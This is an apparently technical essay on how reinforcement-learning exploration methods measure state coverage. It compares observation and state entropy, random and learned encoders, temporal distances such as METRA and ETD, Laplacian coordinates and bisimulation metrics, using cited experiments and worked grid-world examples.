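Ranking policies by observation entropy gives the same order as ranking them by state entropy if noise minus blur is about the same for every policy the agent might choose. Sensors that identify the state with little error meet this condition because they keep both noise and blur small. Some benchmark designers colour the floor so that a camera image reveals the robot's position, which reduces blur. Constant noise is not enough, because the agent may still increase its state entropy by moving among states that look alike. Before relying on observation entropy, a designer should check whether any behaviour exposes the agent to more noise and whether its sensors miss important differences between states.

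If every state has its own image and there is no noise, discrete observation entropy equals state entropy. But the nearest-neighbour estimator uses distances between images instead of calculating this entropy, so it can still reward brightening the picture more than moving the object. This is one reason many algorithms encode images before comparing them, although the encoder, even a random one, then determines how far apart they are.

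Whether a random picture counts as noise also depends on how one defines the state. A screen picture that changes at random at every step does not help to predict anything, so the state can leave it out, and watching the screen then adds nothing to state entropy. If the state includes the picture, as in the grid world with 371 states, the noise term disappears and watching the screen counts fully as state coverage. The irrelevant lamp is a similar case. A camera that shows it clearly makes observation entropy a more accurate proxy for state entropy, but the agent also earns reward for flipping the switch.

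## Do random or learned encoders give a better space for coverage?

Designers who encode images before comparing them can train the encoder or leave its weights at their random starting values. Random encoders have done well in experiments with simulated robots on plain backgrounds, while trained encoders have mostly done better in games with busier images. But most of these experiments measure how well an agent later performs a task, which is weak evidence about whether the encoder measures coverage correctly.

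### What each encoder keeps

A random encoder that only took weighted sums of pixels would have the same faults as pixel distance. Let A be a matrix with m rows whose entries are independent, normally distributed and have variance 1/m. For any two images x and y,

E‖Ax − Ay‖² = ‖x − y‖²

with the average taken over the random draw of A. With 50 rows, the distances are typically off by about 10%. Brightening the whole picture slightly would therefore still count, on average, for more than moving a small block.

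Actual encoders also contain nonlinear steps that affect which differences count. Seo and colleagues use a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, then rescale the output so that every embedding has the same mean and spread. If the network's offsets start at zero, as is common, scaling every pixel's brightness by the same factor leaves the embedding unchanged. So a random encoder isn't neutral, because the choice of architecture affects what it ignores.

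*Behavior From the Void* trains its encoder with contrastive learning. It makes two copies of each image with small random shifts and colour changes, and trains the encoder to place the two copies close together and different images far apart. The encoder learns to discard whatever the alterations change and keep what distinguishes one image from another. On a plain table, shifting the picture by a few pixels looks the same as pushing the block by a few pixels, so the encoder also learns to ignore small pushes.

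With inverse dynamics, the encoder is trained so that a second network can infer which action led from one image to the next. A randomly flickering screen carries no information about the action, so the encoder can drop it. It keeps a lamp that the agent can switch, even if the lamp affects nothing else. Burda and colleagues warn that inverse dynamics may also drop important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. In the example of the arm and the block, the network can infer the motor commands from the arm's movement alone, even when the hand touches the block, so the embedding may omit the block.

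Reconstruction trains an encoder together with a second network that rebuilds the image from the embedding. The error is summed over pixels, so the embedding tends to keep whatever fills a large part of the image, even if it is irrelevant, and can lose a small object. An encoder can also be trained on a different task, such as naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A robot's label stays the same when it bends its leg, so this training does little to preserve information about posture.

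Burda and colleagues rated four kinds of features on the three qualities they want in a feature space.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Reconstruction | No | Yes | Yes |

### One objective with four encoders

Seo and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of random and learned encoders. Their method, RE3, gives an agent an entropy reward based on nearest-neighbour distances between embeddings from a fixed random encoder. The encoder reduces three stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels to 50 numbers. They replaced the random encoder with one trained by contrastive learning, one trained by inverse dynamics, or ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. The policy had its own encoder, so the replacement affected only the entropy reward.

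The agents controlled simulated robots from camera images and received a task reward as well as the entropy reward. Over five runs per method, agents with the random encoder needed less experience to learn than those with any of the other three. On Hopper Hop, a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, the inverse-dynamics version used about twice as much computation over 500,000 steps. Results on this task changed little when the researchers varied which nearest neighbour they used, from the first to the ninth, or drew the random weights in three different ways.

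They also pretrained the Hopper for 500,000 steps without a task reward and measured the entropy of its joint readings, which an agent that sees only images never receives. Over three runs, the random encoder led to higher joint entropy than the contrastive and inverse-dynamics encoders. Agents pretrained with it also learned hopping and standing faster. The joint-entropy comparison didn't include ImageNet features.

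Seo and colleagues attribute the random encoder's advantage over the two trained encoders to stability, meaning that the distance between two given states never changes during training. The ImageNet encoder was also fixed but did worse at the tasks, so stability can't be the whole explanation. Seo and colleagues suggest it did worse because photographs look too different from images of simulated robots.

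Another test changed the background colour at random. The nearest neighbours in pixel space were images with similar backgrounds, while an ensemble of several random encoders found images with similar joint positions and different backgrounds. Averaging over differently initialized networks can reduce the influence of colour and texture. However, the test consists only of examples of neighbours, and the main experiments used a single encoder, which may be more sensitive to colour.

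Pretraining with a random encoder helped agents in MiniGrid, but pretraining with a contrastive encoder did not work well. MiniGrid is a set of grid worlds in which the agent receives three numbers for each of the 7 by 7 cells in front of it, rather than an image. Seo and colleagues pretrained agents in a large empty room and then had them learn tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. They trained the contrastive encoder on randomly shifted copies of what the agent saw, and they explain its poor results by saying that the usual alterations suit only images. The view in MiniGrid moves with the agent, so shifting it by one row is much like taking a step forward. Training on shifted copies therefore teaches the encoder to treat neighbouring positions as the same place.

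The random encoder also did better than the contrastive one on various Atari games, but it had an advantage in tuning. Seo and colleagues tried weights of up to 0.01 for the random encoder's entropy reward and chose 0.01 for two of the six games, but they tried only 0.0001 and 0.001 for the contrastive encoder. They expected pretrained fixed encoders to be more useful in visually complex environments and did not conclude that training an encoder is unnecessary.

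### Where trained encoders do better

The experiments in *Behavior From the Void* support the opposite conclusion. Its method, APT, maximizes entropy in the space of a contrastive encoder that trains throughout. In 26 Atari games, agents explored for 250 million steps without seeing the score, then had 100,000 steps to learn to maximize it. The table shows their results on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert human play.

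| Training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy with a contrastive encoder | 47.5 | 69.6 |
| Entropy with a fixed random encoder | 33.2 | 41.1 |
| No pretraining | 26.8 | 35.7 |

In APT, pretraining with a random encoder was better than no pretraining but lost much of the gain from a learned encoder. This does not strictly conflict with the RE3 results, because RE3's Atari agents had access to the game score while they explored. APT's agents had only the entropy reward during pretraining, and they explored that way for much longer.

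In theory, though, contrastive features could hide differences in coverage. Contrastive training tends to spread its data evenly over a sphere, and its data come from the agent's own visits. In the extreme, it would make any policy look evenly spread, like the flattening coordinate in the corridor. Liu and Abbeel therefore tested whether the entropy reward still mattered. In Ms. Pac-Man, they compared their agent with one that had the same kind of encoder but got a reward only for staying alive. The agent with the entropy reward visited nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the game's memory, so the encoder had evidently not flattened everything.

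Burda and colleagues compared features for curiosity, a reward for prediction errors. Random and inverse-dynamics features nearly tied across 48 Atari games, with inverse-dynamics features leading to a higher game score in 55% of them. Features from reconstruction did no better than either in the games tested. Learned features did have an advantage when an agent moved to a new level of Super Mario Bros. Curiosity training with either random or inverse-dynamics features helped on a second daytime level, but only training with inverse-dynamics features helped on a night level with different colours. Because a single random network failed on the night level, the ensemble's success in the colour test is less reassuring.

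Results on curiosity are only indirect evidence about entropy, because curiosity rewards errors in predicting embeddings, while the entropy reward depends on how far apart embeddings lie. An encoder can produce embeddings that are easy to predict even though the distances between them mean little.

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found a clearer difference with a reward that is closer to coverage. For a state with features φ, the agent receives

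b = φᵀC⁻¹φ

where C is the matrix Σ φφᵀ + λI from Wagenmaker and colleagues' measure of coverage, with the sum taken over the earlier states of the same episode. If the features only identify the state, b is about 1/N after N visits, so the reward is a smooth version of a visit count. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, this reward worked much better with inverse-dynamics features than with a random encoder.

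MiniHack's observations include a clock, so no two observations in an episode are the same. An agent rewarded for each new observation failed completely. A random encoder cannot separate the clock from the rest of the observation, whereas an encoder trained with inverse dynamics can drop it because the time doesn't help predict the action. Hand-picked features did not generalize across tasks either. Counting the agent's positions solved a task with several rooms but failed on a task called Freeze, while counting the game's text messages solved Freeze but failed on the rooms task.

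A trained encoder can also learn the wrong features. In *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Ermolov and Sebe (2020) plotted one walk through the game Montezuma's Revenge in several feature spaces. Contrastive features, trained here to recognize what comes next in a sequence, tracked repetitive animations irrelevant to exploration. Inverse dynamics features gave a better arrangement than random features but mixed up places that were far apart. The inverse dynamics network inferred the right action only about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, so it often had little to learn from.

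Ermolov and Sebe's curiosity method uses an encoder trained to place images close together if they occur within a step or two of each other. When they replaced it with a random encoder, the score fell in all six Atari games they tested, including from 2,276 to 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. However, they ran the random encoder only once per game and the trained one five times.

Random encoders seem to work when most of what changes in the image matters, while trained encoders seem to do better when there are clocks, animations and other distractions. Burda and colleagues likewise expect random features to be enough when images are simple. None of these comparisons varied only the distractions, so the pattern could have other causes.

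### When the encoder changes during training

If the encoder trains while the agent explores, the reward function keeps changing. The reward for visiting a state always falls as the agent visits similar states more often, which is the purpose of a coverage objective. But if training doubles the distances between embeddings in one room, a reward equal to the log distance rises by log 2, about 0.69, for every visit there, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The agent's earlier estimates of how much reward each action leads to are then wrong. Liu and Abbeel name the changing reward as a challenge for their method.

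Many programs divide the reward by a running estimate of its size. This corrects for changes that scale all distances equally, but not for changes that make distances in one room grow relative to those in another.

Stored embeddings cause a second problem. Suppose training rotates the whole embedding space by 60 degrees. All distances within the space stay the same, so the entropy does too. But if the program compares new embeddings with ones stored before the rotation, a state whose embedding has length one can lie at a distance of one from its own earlier embedding, so the agent could earn a novelty reward by standing still.

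Re-encoding the stored states removes this error but takes more computation. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, does this for one of its two entropy rewards, re-encoding a memory of 2,048 states after each round of data collection. This reward uses a fixed random network, but the embeddings still change because the network's input is a set of features that the policy keeps learning. For the other reward, which uses a trained encoder, the program keeps the old embeddings.

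RE3 avoids both problems because its random encoder works directly on the images. It encodes each new state once and stores the result. By Seo and colleagues' count, this adds the equivalent of one encoder pass per training step, compared with 2,048 for contrastive learning and more than 3,072 for inverse dynamics.

A designer could also train an encoder and then freeze it, but training requires a varied set of states, which exploration is supposed to provide. Burda and colleagues point out that data from random actions would mostly show states near the starting point. An encoder trained on such data may be unreliable in places the agent has yet to discover.

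Changes in the representation can also be useful. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* studies agents that train to reach a single goal without any reward from the environment. Contrastive training gives states that tend to follow one another similar embeddings. Under an assumption about how well this training works, the agent in effect maximizes the sum over time of

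r(s) = ψ(s)ᵀψ(g)

where ψ(s) is the embedding of the current state and ψ(g) that of the goal. Before the agent finds the goal, training makes the embeddings of the states it visits less similar to the goal's, so it moves on to other places. Once it finds the goal, similarity rises along the successful path, and the agent returns.

To test whether the representation alone can change where an agent goes, researchers edited the embeddings directly. When they gave a patch of the maze the goal's embedding, the agent kept detouring to it, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided it and found other routes. The maze and the goal stayed the same, so changing the representation was enough to change where the agent went.

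This way of exploring does not require a neural network, since it also appeared when the agent kept a separate vector for each state in a table. But when the researchers replaced the vectors with an independent similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Short vectors cannot represent every pair independently, so an update for one pair also affects others.

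*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) similarly measures novelty in features that predict future states. Such features can filter out a noisy television, but the measured novelty of a place then depends on how well the agent currently understands its environment, as the paper notes, as well as on where the agent has been.

### Encoders and world models

Recent agents often learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from their actions, and measure novelty in its internal features. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 rewards for exploring without a task with three ways of learning these features. Nine rewards measure curiosity, four measure state entropy, and eleven measure how reliably an agent can produce distinguishable outcomes. The world model learns its features by reconstructing each observation,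 by predicting the embedding of the next observation, or by redundancy reduction, which matches the features to the current embedding while keeping them from duplicating one another.

The best combination depended on the environment, the sensors and the test. When a simulated walking robot moved on to new tasks, redundancy reduction could work very well with joint readings, while reconstruction worked particularly well with camera images for curiosity and entropy rewards. Reconstruction also gave the best results for entropy in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools. But many of the entropy and control rewards that had beaten random exploration with the robots' joint readings gave no benefit in Craftax.

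A designer can combine random and trained features. Never Give Up does this, and it was the best pretraining reward when agents went on to practise in Craftax. It multiplies novelty within an episode, measured with trained inverse-dynamics features, by novelty over all of training, measured by a second network's error in predicting a random network's output. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent pretrained with it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent without pretraining.

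Among the entropy rewards, how the encoder was trained made a large difference. Proto-RL trains its encoder to group states by their similarity to learned prototypes. Across nine settings, it improved later performance by an average of 25.8% of the score of an agent trained on the task, while a variant of APT lowered it by 1.7%. But this variant replaced contrastive learning with training that directly increases the distances between neighbours, so the encoder could raise the reward without any change in behaviour. Its low score is therefore not evidence against contrastive features. The RE3 variant also differs from the original, because its random network receives the world model's changing features instead of images.

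### Does a useful encoder measure coverage correctly?

Keller and colleagues judge exploration by how well the resulting world model supports later control. They regard state coverage as a useful proxy that doesn't specify what an agent should learn. By their standard, an encoder can be good because it leaves things out. An encoder that records only a block's position would prepare a robot arm well for tidying a table but would be useless for measuring coverage of the arm's postures.

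Whether an encoder measures coverage correctly depends on which coordinates count. If the encoder preserves all the information in these coordinates, the change-of-variables rule implies that it ranks policies correctly when the average log of its local stretch is about the same for every policy. The embedding usually has more dimensions than the state, so this stretch is √det(JᵀJ), where J is the encoder's Jacobian.

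Camera images can easily violate the condition. One example is an arm that is a single rigid rod, filmed from far above. Its state consists of its angle θ from the vertical and the direction in which it leans. If the encoder outputs the tip's position in the image, the stretch is proportional to sin θ cos θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. The stretch is zero when the rod is upright, because turning the base then doesn't change the image, and when the rod lies flat, because a slight tilt then moves the tip almost straight towards the camera. A policy that covers upright or flat postures therefore gets less credit than one that covers an equal range of angles around 45 degrees.

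The joint-entropy result for the Hopper comes closest to testing encoders as measures of coverage, but it compares policies trained with different encoders. The random encoder may therefore have won because its distances were more accurate, or because a fixed reward is easier to learn from. A cleaner test would take a fixed set of policies, calculate the entropy of the states they visit with each encoder, and check which encoder's ranking of the policies best matches the ranking in the chosen coordinates.

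Comparisons of exploration methods often do not settle whether random or learned encoders give a better space for coverage. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that performance fell less with entropy rewards than with other rewards when agents had to learn from partial colour images of a grid world. But it did not examine how the choice of representation affects the performance of rewards based on state counts.

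## Does counting steps between states give a less arbitrary distance?

Suppose two cells of a grid lie side by side with a wall between them, and the nearest opening in the wall is four rows up. On the map the cells are 1 apart, but a robot that moves one cell at a time needs 9 steps to get from one to the other: four up, one across and four down. The temporal distance between two states is the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. It depends on what the agent can do in its environment, so it seems less arbitrary than a distance between pixels or embeddings.

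*The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) uses two rooms to show why the difference matters. If an agent's reward rises as its x and y coordinates approach those of a goal in the other room, the agent may learn to walk up to the wall and stay there. Similarly, a coverage objective based on map distance counts the cell behind the wall as nearly the same as one the agent has already visited, so the agent gains little by finding the opening.

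### Skills that travel far

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses temporal distance to teach an agent a set of skills, each selected by a vector z. The agent draws z at random at the start of an episode, keeps it until the end, and chooses its actions based on z and the current state.

Many earlier methods make skills differ by maximizing the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, and each ends at its own spot on the floor. The final position then identifies the skill, so the mutual information is log 4, the maximum for four skills, whether the spots are ten metres or one centimetre apart. Stretching the coordinates leaves mutual information unchanged, so it does not depend on how far apart the skills end. Park and colleagues argue that this is why such methods often learn static behaviours that differ only slightly.

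Their own objective replaces mutual information with a quantity that depends on distance:

I_W(S; Z) = W( p(s, z), p(s)p(z) )

Here p(s, z) is the distribution of states paired with the skills that led to them, and p(s)p(z) is the distribution after shuffling the pairings at random. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It is much larger when the skills end ten metres apart than when they end a centimetre apart.

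The Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate directly. An equivalent formula looks for a function that scores true pairs of states and skills higher than shuffled ones, where the score may not change faster than the distance between pairs. Park and colleagues simplify this function to φ(s)ᵀz, where φ is a neural network that places each state on a map with few dimensions. They consider only the last state of an episode and write its position on the map as the sum of the moves that led there. This gives

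maximize E Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀz, subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for consecutive states s and s′

At each step, the agent gets a reward for moving in direction z on the map. The map and the policy train together on the same objective. Without the constraint, the network could increase the reward by enlarging the map, much as separating points could raise the score with Guo and colleagues' learned similarity.

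Limiting the length of each step on the map also limits the distance between any two states. Nine steps connect the two cells beside the wall, and each step covers at most 1, so the cells can be at most 9 apart on the map. In general, no two states can be farther apart on the map than their temporal distance. They can be closer, and many must be if the map has few dimensions. Because the objective rewards long journeys, the network should use its dimensions for whatever takes the agent longest to change.

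Under simplifying assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that a linear version of the method is equivalent to principal component analysis with distances measured in steps. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which data vary most. When the network mapped the simulated Ant's states to two dimensions, it learned the robot's horizontal position. Crossing the floor takes the Ant many more steps than bending a leg.

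The researchers compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, with eight runs per method in the main comparisons. In two environments the agents received joint readings and positions, and in the other three they received only camera images. METRA was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using images. When the researchers froze the learned skills and trained a second policy to choose among them, METRA was best or close to best on all five test tasks.

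Comparing METRA with LSD, one of the 11 methods, comes close to isolating the effect of the distance, because LSD's objective has the same form but uses straight-line distance between raw states. LSD learned to move robots around from joint readings but not from images. Methods that seek new states of any kind mostly produced chaotic movements and left much of the floor unvisited. That comparison is harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues scored the walking robots by floor position, so new postures earned no credit.

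The designer chooses the size of the map, which affects how much besides position counts toward the distance. Larger maps generally led to more varied skills. With a discrete set of skills instead of a continuous one, agents also learned backflips and static postures.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Temporal distance is easy to define if every action has a definite result. But suppose the robot can also try to jump over the wall. Half the time it lands on the other side after one step, and half the time it falls into a pit and never gets out. The minimum number of steps to the other cell is now 1, but the average for a robot that jumps is infinite.

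Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, propose a distance for such cases, the successor distance:

d(s, g) = min log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ]

The minimum is over all policies, and p(g | s) is the discounted share of time that an agent starting in s spends in g. The agent has to reach g before it can spend time there, so p(g | s) equals p(g | g) times E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g and γ^T counts as zero if it never does. The successor distance is therefore −log E[γ^T] under the best policy. In a deterministic environment, this is the smallest number of steps from s to g multiplied by log(1/γ).

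Myers and colleagues prove that the successor distance obeys the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random, so the distance from one state to another is never greater than the total distance through a third. They argue that earlier definitions of temporal distance for random environments lacked this property. The successor distance is a quasimetric instead of a metric because the distance from s to g can differ from the distance from g to s.

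For the robot that can jump, the distance depends on how we treat chance. The table lists successor distances divided by log(1/γ), which converts them into steps.

| Way of counting | Best route | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible steps | Jump | 1 |
| Fewest steps on average | Opening | 9 |
| Successor distance, γ = 0.99 | Opening | 9 |
| Successor distance, γ = 0.9 | Jump | 7.6 |

A lower γ makes a quick gamble more attractive relative to a slow, safe route. All four rows have the same dynamics, so a designer cannot use the dynamics to choose among them.

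Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, turn the successor distance into an exploration reward called ETD. For each new state, the agent receives the distance from the closest state it has already visited in the same episode:

b(sₜ) = min over k < t of d(sₖ, sₜ)

Jiang and colleagues use the distance under the agent's current policy instead of the minimum over all policies, because they can learn it from the agent's own trajectories. They train a network to distinguish states that came later in a trajectory from unrelated ones. The score for a pair of states x and y is c(y) − d(x, y), and the structure of the network for d guarantees the triangle inequality. After training, they discard c and keep d.

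They first tested the distance in a spiral maze, using 100 random 50-step episodes. The learned distance from a given cell increased along the spiral and closely matched the true distance. Distances between inverse-dynamics embeddings did not change smoothly along the path. A classifier trained to recognize whether two states lie within a few steps of each other worked for nearby states but could not tell most of the distant ones apart.

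ETD also learned faster than seven earlier methods on eight hard MiniGrid tasks with rare task rewards. On the hardest, it needed about half as much experience as NovelD, the strongest competitor, which gives a bonus only the first time a state appears in an episode. When the researchers added random noise to every observation, no state ever repeated and NovelD failed completely. ETD still worked and did better than the elliptical bonus of Henaff and colleagues.

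The methods in these comparisons differ in several ways, but Jiang and colleagues also kept their reward and replaced only the distance. On a task with keys, boxes and obstructed doors, ETD's distance led to better results than distances between inverse-dynamics embeddings. On a simpler task with one key and one door, the choice of distance made little difference.

### Distance from the future

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* presents C-TeC, which trains on similar pairs of states but compares the current state with a later one from the same trajectory instead of with earlier ones. The reward is the distance between the later state's embedding and the embedding of the current state and action. It is high where the future is far away or hard to predict.

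If the network were perfect, the average reward would be minus the relative entropy between the states that follow this action and the states that follow actions in general. Relative entropy does not depend on coordinates, but the trained network's reward depends on several design choices. Summing the absolute differences between embeddings worked best for simulated robots, while straight-line distance worked best in the game Craftax. Exploration was much worse when the embeddings were not rescaled to length one.

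The researchers compared C-TeC with ETD, without any task reward. Both methods covered about the same amount of a maze with the Ant. C-TeC covered more with a humanoid robot, though its results varied more between runs, and ETD covered more with an arm that has to move a cube between bins. C-TeC did much better in Crafter, a survival game similar to Craftax. The researchers suspect that looking ahead helps in Crafter because some states open up many further possibilities. They tried several settings for C-TeC but took ETD's settings from its original paper, which may have favoured C-TeC.

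The designer can also choose which part of the future state to give C-TeC. In one set of experiments it received the full state, and in another only the position of the robot's torso or the cube. It covered more than the other exploration methods in both cases. The second version still trains on the time between states, but the designer chose the coordinates by hand.

### Distances from a random walk

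An older approach treats the environment as a graph. Each state is a node, and the connection between two states is stronger the more often a fixed behaviour policy moves between them. Wu and colleagues train a network to find functions f₁ to f_d that change as little as possible from one state to the next:

minimize E Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))²

The functions must also have a fixed average size and be linearly independent, so that they don't all become zero or identical. The solutions are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian matrix with the smallest eigenvalues λ, and their values at a state are that state's coordinates. The first function is constant, so it doesn't distinguish between states. In an environment of two rooms joined by a narrow door, the second function is nearly constant within each room and changes at the door.

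Researchers had assumed that a short distance in these coordinates meant that one state was easy to reach from the other. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents counterexamples in which a state closer to the goal in the maze is farther from it in these coordinates than a more distant state is. The paper corrects this by dividing each coordinate by √λ. If all the coordinates are kept, the squared distance is then proportional to the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back, called the commute time. Agents rewarded for reducing the rescaled distance to a goal needed less than half as many steps to reach the same performance as agents using the original distance.

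*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the rescaled coordinates to divide an environment into well-connected regions and plan routes between them. The planner outperformed commonly used model-free methods on a selection of goal-reaching tasks. The coordinates are therefore useful for navigation, but commute time can differ greatly from temporal distance. Suppose the detour around the wall is a corridor one cell wide. Walking straight through it takes 9 steps, while a robot that chooses at random between forward and back takes 81 on average, and 162 for the round trip.

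The quality of the coordinates also depends on how well connected the environment is. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study how well the first k coordinates can represent a value function v, which gives the relative future reward an agent can expect from each state. They prove that

error ≤ ‖r̄‖ / √(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖ √(2ε / (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ))

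where r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average and ε measures how far the learned coordinates fall short of the best ones. The first term is the cost of dropping the remaining coordinates. It grows as λ₂ shrinks, and λ₂ is small when narrow passages separate parts of the environment.

Giorgi and colleagues simulated grids of 15 by 15 cells and found that the error with 20 coordinates rose as they added walls, up to a total of 50. So the coordinates may be least accurate where walls make the number of steps differ most from the distance on the map. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and it concerns the prediction of rewards, so it doesn't establish how large the error in a coverage score would be.

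### How far does the invariance go?

Park and colleagues describe temporal distance as invariant to the state representation, because it depends only on the environment's dynamics. This is correct for one-to-one redescriptions. Renaming every state doesn't change the number of steps in a route, so the engineers who record x and x² would agree on every temporal distance. Wu and colleagues tested their method on the same four rooms with three inputs: a cell's number, its coordinates and a picture from above. The exact Laplacian coordinates are the same for all three, although a network may approximate them better from one input than another.

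Other choices do change the distance. The table shows how many decisions the robot needs to get from one side of the wall to the other if the floor is otherwise open.

| Change | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| New coordinates or colours | 9 |
| The robot starts facing up and must turn to change direction | 11 |
| The same, and it must face up again at the end | 13 |
| Each decision moves the robot two cells, unless a wall stops it | 6 |
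| The robot can climb the wall in three steps | 3 |

In the fifth row, the robot chooses up twice and across once, which takes it one cell too far. It then chooses down twice and back once, and the wall stops it in the right cell. Park and colleagues repeated every action twice for the two robots that learned to walk from images. Making every step shorter would lengthen all distances by about the same factor, but changing the available actions can affect some distances much more than others.

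C-TeC's humanoid is a real example of the last row. It learned to leave its maze by jumping over the wall, which it did not learn with any of the other exploration methods. A wall separates two places only for an agent that cannot jump over it. Even if the agent can, distances learned from its behaviour stay large until it discovers the jump.

This dependence on behaviour affects all the methods in practice. ETD learns distances under the current policy, C-TeC learns from stored trajectories of past policies, and the Laplacian requires a fixed behaviour policy. METRA defines its constraint over every possible step but can apply it only to steps the agent has taken. The distance between two states can therefore change during training even though the environment stays the same.

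When some transitions are one-way, there is also a choice about whether distance should depend on direction. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 20 steps to climb back. METRA measures straight-line distance on its map, which is the same in both directions, so the top and bottom can be at most 1 apart. Commute time adds the distances in the two directions. ETD can keep them separate. A symmetric version of ETD did almost as well in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but they note that most transitions in their environments are reversible.

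Temporal distance also depends on what the state includes. If the state includes noise, the exact distance does not protect against the noisy-TV problem, although Jiang and colleagues say that its invariance helps. Suppose a screen shows one of 1,000 images at random at every step. A robot waiting for a particular image could see it after one step, but needs 1,000 steps on average. With γ at 0.99, the successor distance to that image is equivalent to about 240 steps. An agent rewarded with the exact distance could therefore get far more reward by watching the screen than by walking around. ETD nevertheless worked with noisy observations, probably because its network learned to ignore the noise.

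Sensors can also leave out too much. Without the coloured floors that Park and colleagues used, many places would produce the same camera image, and the number of steps between two images would not be well defined.

### From distance to coverage

People who agree on the distances may still disagree about which agent covers more, because the ranking can depend on the scale at which they measure coverage. Suppose one agent visits every cell of an open room of 10 by 10 cells, and another visits every cell of a corridor 60 cells long. We can measure coverage by the largest number of visited states that are all at least r steps apart. With r = 1, the agent in the room scores 100 and the agent in the corridor scores 60. With r = 10, they score 3 and 6, so the larger scale favours the agent that travels farther.

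At the smallest scale, every state counts once, however far it is from the others, so the count depends entirely on how the designer divides the environment into states. If the agent in the corridor can also switch a lamp on and off from anywhere, the count at r = 1 doubles from 60 to 120. At r = 10, the lamp raises the count only from 6 to 7. Temporal distance can therefore reduce the effect of an irrelevant detail, but only if someone chooses a large enough scale.

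Using entropy instead of a count requires a reference measure, and if every state gets the same weight, the result again depends on how the designer divides the states. The Laplacian methods of Wu and colleagues and Giorgi and colleagues weight states by how often the behaviour policy visits them, so the measure depends on the agent's behaviour. With geometry-aware entropy, the designer has to choose how quickly similarity falls as the number of steps between states grows.

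METRA avoids a fixed scale by rewarding distance travelled on its map, but the designer still chooses the number of dimensions. ETD needs a rule for combining the distances from earlier states. Jiang and colleagues tried using the distance from the closest state, the distance from the tenth closest and the average distance from the ten closest, among other rules. Using the closest state worked best, but they judged the rules by how well the agent learned its tasks.

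Even at a suitable scale, irrelevant details can inflate coverage. Suppose an agent stands still and turns a dial that has 1,000 positions and affects nothing else. If moving to the next position takes one step, the agent covers 1,000 states at r = 1 and 100 at r = 10, far more than the agents in the room and the corridor at either scale. The distances are correct, because turning the dial from one end to the other takes 999 steps.

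## Can states be grouped by what they lead to?

Temporal distance counts the thousand positions of a useless dial as a thousand states because it starts by treating every state as distinct. A designer could instead start by treating all states as the same and separate two only if they lead to different outcomes that matter. If nothing that matters ever depends on the dial, all its positions count as one state.

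*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) traces the idea of grouping states by what they lead to back to research on concurrency, the study of processes that run at the same time. In a Markov decision process, two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. An algorithm can find these groups by starting with all states in one group and splitting it wherever rewards differ. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching the other groups, and repeats this step until no group changes.

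### A distance based on consequences

These groups are all or nothing, since a difference of 0.001 in reward separates two states completely. The bisimulation metric measures how much two states differ:

d(s, t) = |R(s) − R(t)| + c W_d(P(s), P(t))

Here R(s) is the average reward in state s under the agent's policy, P(s) is the distribution of the next state, and c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets how much the future counts. W_d is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, using d as the distance between states. If each state has only one possible successor, W_d is the distance d between the two successors. This version for a fixed policy comes from *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). An older version compares the two states under every action and uses the action that makes them differ most.

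Suppose a robot's environment has four states: a red hall, a blue hall, a charging dock and a storeroom. From either hall the robot goes to the dock, and in the dock or the storeroom it stays where it is. Only the dock gives a reward, of 1 per step. With c = 0.9, the distances are

d(dock, storeroom) = 1 + 0.9 d(dock, storeroom) = 10

d(red, blue) = 0 + 0.9 d(dock, dock) = 0

d(red, dock) = 1 + 0.9 d(dock, dock) = 1

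d(red, storeroom) = 0 + 0.9 d(dock, storeroom) = 9

The red and blue halls differ only in wall colour, so the distance between them is zero and they have the same distances to the dock and the storeroom, even though their camera images may differ in almost every pixel. Neither the halls nor the storeroom gives a reward, but each hall is 9 from the storeroom because only the halls lead to a reward. The designer had to mark only the dock as valuable, and the dynamics determined how much the other differences mattered.

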